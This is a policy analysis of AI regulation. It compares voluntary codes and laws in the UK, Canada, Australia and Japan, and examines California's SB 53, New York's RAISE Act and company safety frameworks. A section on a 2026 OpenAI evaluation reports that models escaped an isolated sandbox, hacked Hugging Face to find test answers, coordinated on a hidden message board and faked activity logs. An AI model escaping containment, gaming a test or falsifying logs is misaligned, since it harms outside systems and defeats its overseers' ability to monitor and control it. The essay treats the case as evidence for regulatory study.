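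Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company relies on an AI model, the clause could make the model's developer count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if the developer refused. Smith opposes the clause and complains that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. On 30 November the government still said it intended to pass the bill.

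These powers would not turn the 2023 principles into law. The content of the powers comes from cybersecurity regulation, and the government acted after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The powers would, however, give officials authority over developers, one of the conditions Britain lacked when it wrote the principles.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement before a dedicated AI bill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its aims are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. G20 leaders would adopt it in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to act sooner, according to *Britain prioritises international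 agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The government has set no date for a bill.

The G7 needed agreement from only seven like-minded governments and still produced a voluntary code with escape clauses. The G20 includes China and Russia as well as the United States, whose president opposes heavy regulation. If Britain waits for the G20 compact and it is voluntary too, Britain will face the same decision about a national law in late 2027 that it faced in 2024.

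### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest British code has no government backing. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December.

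Under the 10 principles from King Charles's AI summit, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, people should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Frontier AI should be approached with caution, and AI should create more fulfilling work (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The King hoped for the principles' "more rapid and practical implementation" (ABC News, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*).

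Reports differ on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as participants who contributed to the text. The only company executive it quotes, George Osborne of OpenAI, said OpenAI welcomed the principles.

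The distinction matters under the British consumer rule on broken codes, because contributing to a discussion is not an undertaking to follow the result. Even a signature would have little effect, since a court could not easily decide whether a chatbot is "honest by design". The foundation offers the principles as values and limits for judging difficult choices, and did not intend them as regulation.

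The principles could still influence the Manchester Compact, because the two share ideas and involve many of the same people. Burnham's four aims also include human control and openness, and he discussed his proposals with Hassabis and with Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the days before he announced them. But he announced them before the principles came out, so a clause on human control in the compact would be weak evidence that the Dumfries text had become binding.

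### Can a country that imports its AI regulate it alone?

| Country | Voluntary text | Law on the same subject | Place in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Generative AI code, September 2023 | Introduced June 2022, died January 2025 | Still voluntary |
| Australia | Safety standard, September 2024 | Proposed the same day, dropped December 2025 | Still voluntary, in a shorter version |
| Japan | Business guidelines, April 2024 | Passed May 2025, without penalties | Still voluntary |
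| UK | Five principles, March 2023 | Promised July 2024, never introduced | Still voluntary |

All four countries depend heavily on models from American companies, which gives their governments a reason to be cautious about imposing costly tests. If one of them did, a developer could release its model elsewhere first, and local businesses would have to wait. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU.

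Those figures are weaker evidence against an AI law than they seem. Britain has no AI act, so something else must have caused its 7 percent, perhaps data protection rules or the companies' own commercial priorities. The EU's AI Act could explain at most part of the remaining four points. Delay also has some benefits if regulators use the time to find a dangerous flaw.

Many South Korean businesses also use American models, and South Korea still passed a binding law, though its fines are small and it has suspended most enforcement. The EU imports most of its leading models too, and developers signed its code within weeks, probably because few would give up a market of about 450 million people. Britain's device law also covered mostly imported products. A camera maker could comply by changing a password and publishing an address, which cost far less than leaving the British market.

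Dependence on imports therefore matters most when a rule is expensive and the market is small. An obligation to report incidents, or to hand over tests that a developer has already run for Californian or European officials, would cost little to meet in Canada or Australia. The four governments mostly considered broader laws, and when those became difficult they returned to voluntary codes without trying a narrower law. Britain's amendment to the cyber bill, which starts from the suppliers of essential services, is the nearest any of them has come to such a law.

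## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws that enforce them, 2023 to 2026

Canada and Australia fell back on voluntary codes when their broad AI laws stalled. California instead passed a narrower law based on safety policies that the leading AI developers had already written for themselves. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is the best-documented American case of a voluntary AI code becoming law. But each company still decides what to promise in its policy. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

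### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security and stronger barriers to misuse before going further. It promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

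A few days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul. The signatories included Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and most of the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. Every company chose its own thresholds, and no one could enforce them.

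Most of the leading developers published a safety framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs shortly before the Paris summit, while xAI released only a draft. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025.

### The bill that failed

California's first attempt to legislate would have required much more than a framework. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write and follow a safety protocol. They would also have needed annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster.

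OpenAI opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

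That argument doesn't explain why Newsom signed a law a year later that also covers only the largest models. The later law differed in how much it required of their developers.

On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state find a workable approach. The group's final report, which the Governor of California (2025) released on 17 June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and the state would collect enough evidence to check their claims.

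### From the frameworks to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 9 July he drew on the working group's recommendations to add a requirement that the largest developers disclose their safety practices, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office.

A California Assembly analysis from that month shows that the bill then required an annual outside audit of whether each company followed its own protocols, starting after a delay so that enough auditors could enter the business. A September Assembly analysis records further amendments "to address opposition concerns", and the final text contains no audit requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.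 Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

In section 1(l) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily made it good practice in the industry to write, use and publish such frameworks. They added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, mentioned the commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

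Neither text names the Seoul commitments, so the law's source is the industry's general practice, which the Seoul summit had spread. A comparison shows how much of that agreement the law contains:

| Seoul commitment | What SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | How it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
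| Explain how it will keep risks below them | How it applies safeguards and reviews them before release or extensive internal use |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Its cybersecurity practices for the weights |
| Assign responsibility within the company | Its internal governance |
| Explain how outsiders help to assess risks | How it uses third parties |
| Do not develop or release a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Nothing |

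The missing item is the only one in the table that could stop a product. The law does not require a developer to include such a promise in its framework, but a developer that includes one must keep it.

### How the law makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same number, so the threshold has outlived the order, which his successor revoked. California counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The main duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year:

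- write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including those in the table;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days;
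- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework.

Suppose a developer's framework says outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the developer releases a model without that testing. Before 2026, California would probably have had to bring a deception case and show that the promise mattered to customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to show that the company did not follow its own framework.

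A company whose framework says only that it "considers" outside testing "where appropriate" could probably skip the test without violating the law. Vague wording is therefore safer for the company, as it is under deception law. The law limits this a little by requiring frameworks to cover certain topics, but it doesn't say how detailed each description must be.

The fine is also modest. The $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and the court can set a lower figure for a less serious violation. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could miss the 15-day reporting deadline without facing that fine.

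Still, the content of the frameworks has become binding. The statute names its voluntary source and carries a penalty. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic's first policy. China took about as long to turn its labelling guide into a mandatory standard. The law requires companies to have a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the level of safety.

### New York and Illinois

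New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

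New York kept some stricter terms. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted the third of these laws, SB 315, in 2026. It requires annual audits starting in 2028, a provision California's legislators had removed from their own bill. An audit could show whether a developer follows its framework, which the public can't tell from reading the framework. It would not necessarily show whether the framework is adequate, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the audits under the White House accord have the same weakness.

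AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Three states adopted versions of this model in little more than a year, which supports the claim that it is politically workable. The only evidence so far on whether it makes anyone safer is from California.

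### Frameworks that promise less

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but also lets it change that framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject it. A developer could drop a test on 1 March, release a model without it on 5 March and publish the change on 30 March, apparently without breaking its framework. A careful reader might notice the change sooner from the report the developer must publish with the model.

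In April 2025, before the law existed, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points.

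Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because its promise had been the clearest. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put several of the strongest safeguards in the second group. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a plan for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some reports.

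Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace and the world is no safer. This is a serious argument, and Han and colleagues' model of two racing teams supports it. But it also means that a developer promises very little by agreeing to pause only if its rivals do, because the promise is weakest when they refuse, which is the situation it was written for.

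A law can solve this problem by imposing the same limit on everyone, but SB 53 holds each company to its own promises, so only a developer that has committed to pause can be fined for failing to do so. If anything, this makes unilateral promises less attractive than before.

The revision also shows how a company can keep its most ambitious promises from becoming legally binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The pause promise may therefore never have been enforceable. The law's publication rule probably made no difference either, because Anthropic published its reasons for the change with the new text, as it had with earlier revisions. The rule would have more effect on a developer that preferred to change its policies quietly.

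### The 2026 OpenAI intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to KQED, citing OpenAI's account, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

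Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the attack on its own. It disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Mission Local reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

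Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident show why:

| Kind of incident that a developer must report | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters model weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
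| A catastrophic risk comes true: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test meant to provoke this | Hidden messages and faked logs, during a test |

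OpenAI lost control of its models, and they harmed an outside company, but the break-in was not reportable as a loss of control because it injured no one. Reporting rules are supposed to inform the state of near misses, but this one mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people.

The deception category is less clear than the official answer suggests. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and faking activity logs was not part of the task. A lawyer could argue that the faked logs were reportable if they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state would have had to prove that they did, and its own emergency office has taken the opposite view.

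As a result, OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders learned. The METR and Redwood investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the report did not really address OpenAI's organisational failures. Wiener said the vetoed bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". That is plausible, but the bill's audits would not have begun until 2026 and might not have come in time to prevent the incident.

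Another clause of SB 53 fits the case better. It requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that were not in place, OpenAI would be violating the law whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Enforcement so far

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not applied them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had complied and called the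 framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI considered the safeguards necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute exposes a weakness in enforcing a framework against the company that wrote it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can publish a vague promise and explain later what it meant. At a hearing on the Hugging Face attack in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

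The attorney general's office began investigating OpenAI over the intrusion and had served it with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, and blames a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

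The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 penalises, but it relies on the older unfair-competition and nuisance laws. One reason may be the size of the penalties. California's unfair-competition statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a violation, so misleading 400 customers could cost a company as much as the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53. Nuisance law also lets a court order a company to remove a danger, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

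### The Carnegie review and California's next proposals

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the most detailed assessment of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026), six days before the lawsuit. In it, Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators may entrench a bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, and they see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. By this standard, the law's first year was disappointing, because the most important evidence about dangerous AI in 2026 came from the victim of an attack and from investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit.

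Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to build up independent evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Several contributors are close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, has since joined Anthropic, another writer now works for California's emergency office, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties make the contributors' support for the law's design unsurprising, but the contributors have little reason to exaggerate its gaps.

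Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that later organised the letter to Senate leaders, made a stronger criticism a year earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should bar developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and let agencies turn the best industry practices into binding standards. Under SB 53, state officials can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

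After the intrusion, California moved quickly towards that position. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as a former opponent of the law. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the EU's code or a federal agreement.

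In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of auditors by January 2029. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said they would add to the patchwork of rules. The laws do not by themselves require developers to hire an auditor.

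Newsom also ordered a study of further measures, including a shutdown mechanism like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would write baseline standards for every AI company, require independent testing throughout a model's life, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These measures all need legislation, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

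### Did the frameworks make the law possible or limit it?

The companies' own frameworks may have made SB 53 possible. By 2025 the leading developers had shown that they could write such documents and still release models, so they could hardly call a requirement to write them unworkable. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, partly because it would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. DuPont had a similar interest in a ban on the chemicals it was ready to replace. A co-sponsor, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, called the law a win for "the AI industry as a whole" (Fortune, 2025).

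The other explanation is that the frameworks capped the law at what companies already did. Comparing the bills gives a rough test, since a cap should have removed whatever went beyond existing practice:

| Provision | Common practice among leading developers? | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
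| Annual outside audit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Not as a firm public promise | Yes | Disclosure only | No |
| Liability for a disaster caused by carelessness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a high threshold |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies' voluntary commitments appear to have mostly capped what the laws required. The requirement that survived intact was the one companies already met, and the expensive additions disappeared. Incident reports and whistleblower protection were gains, since no company had offered the state either. But the threshold for reporting an incident was so high that the first big accident did not reach it.

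The table cannot show that the frameworks caused the cap. SB 1047 also included a safety protocol, but it failed because of its additional provisions. Industry opposition and a governor willing to use his veto would have limited any bill in 2025, with or without voluntary frameworks. New York's experience supports this, since its legislature passed a stronger bill and then accepted California's version to get the governor's signature. In the EU, where legislators wrote the duty first, a developer must reduce systemic risks regardless of what it commits to in its own policy.

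The frameworks probably both helped California pass a law and limited what it required, at different stages. They gave Wiener a bill that Newsom would sign, which he lacked in 2024, and they gave opponents a natural limit on what to accept. SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill, and without the frameworks California might have passed only those protections in 2025. The frameworks seem to limit legislation less now that there is a law to amend. Illinois has added audits, and California officials have proposed state-written standards. If the next governor and legislature adopt those standards, a developer will no longer be able to meet its main safety duty by promising less in its framework.
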